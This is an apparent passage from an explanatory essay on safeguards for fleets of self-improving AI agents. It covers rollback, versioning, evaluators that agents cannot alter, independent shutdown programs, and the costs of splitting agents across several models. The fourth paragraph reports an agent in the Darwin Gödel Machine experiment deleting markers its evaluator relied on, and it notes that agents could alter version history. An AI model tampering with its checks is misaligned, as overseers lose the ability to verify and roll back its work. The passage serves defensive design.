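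Some information should be shared without delay. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that keeps using an old shipping address after another agent has updated it. The company could share such facts immediately, along with warnings about known faults, and hold back only lessons about how to work. In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked best when they came early.

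### Going back to an earlier version

If a bad change gets through anyway, the company needs to restore an earlier version. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping versions of everything an agent can change, including its prompts, tools and individual memories, and treating rollback as routine.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, used simulated robots to compare checking updates before release with checking them afterward. They deliberately made 12 updates worse. A test before release stopped all 12, but also rejected 22.5% of the updates they had not altered. A detector that monitored for drops in performance after release, so that the system could roll back, caught nine of the 12. The test's calibration almost guaranteed that it would stop all 12, which makes its perfect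 score less impressive.

Rollback also leaves some damage in place. Lonkar notes that restoring an agent's configuration cannot reverse what it has already done outside the system, such as leaking a password. Other agents may also have adopted that agent's lessons, so the company needs a record of which agents read them. An old version may no longer suit its surroundings, a problem Qin and colleagues describe for robot skills. Returning all 1,000 agents to last month's tools at once would itself change the whole fleet, so the company may want to try it on a few agents first.

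These safeguards work only if the agents cannot alter them. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment deleted the markers that its evaluator relied on, and an agent with similar access could alter the version history. MOSS looks up which version to restore in a separate record of the last one that worked, so an outdated update request cannot trap it in a loop of rollbacks. A company would also need to keep such a record where the agents cannot write to it. Lonkar recommends logging every use of the final test tasks and advises against relying on a learned classifier alone for rules that an agent must never break.

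Ghanem adds that the system's shutdown mechanism should not depend on the model it controls. If an attacker has compromised that model, every check that runs on it may fail at once. A simple separate program could trigger the shutdown, with a person responsible for its settings. Such a program can still miss problems, because isolating an evaluator from the agents protects it from tampering but does not improve its tests.

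### What separation costs

Suppose all 1,000 coding agents run on the company's best model and fail together on 1% of days. The company then divides them equally among five models. The other models are slightly worse, so each group fails on 1.2% of days, and the average loss rises from 10 services a day to 12. The share of days with at least one failed group also rises, from 1% to almost 6%. But if the groups fail independently, the chance of losing more than 200 services on the same day falls from 1% to 0.14%.

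If half of each group's failures come from a fault that all five models share, that chance falls only to about 0.6%. The company would still pay to run all five, so it should measure how often they fail together before it buys them.

Dividing a fleet among five models gives up many of the savings of a single system. Each group produces less data, so faults take longer to appear. A fault with a 0.1% chance per agent per day appears about once a day in a fleet of 1,000, but about once every five days in a group of 200. If one team needs a day to adapt and test a repair for each model, the last group waits five days. Agents that pass work to one another also need more tests, because five kinds of agent can form 25 combinations of sender and receiver.

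A safeguard can also look better than it is if the company counts only failures. Qin and colleagues built a shield to block unsafe robot actions. It removed 98% to 100% of violations on five of six tasks, but it discarded so many actions that the robots never completed a task.

The company can keep these costs down by using separation only where a joint failure would do the most damage. If 5% of changes affect release tools or permissions, running a second evaluator on only those changes adds about 5% more evaluations. The remaining changes could go through one evaluator and a staged release, which takes longer but leaves engineers only one system to maintain.
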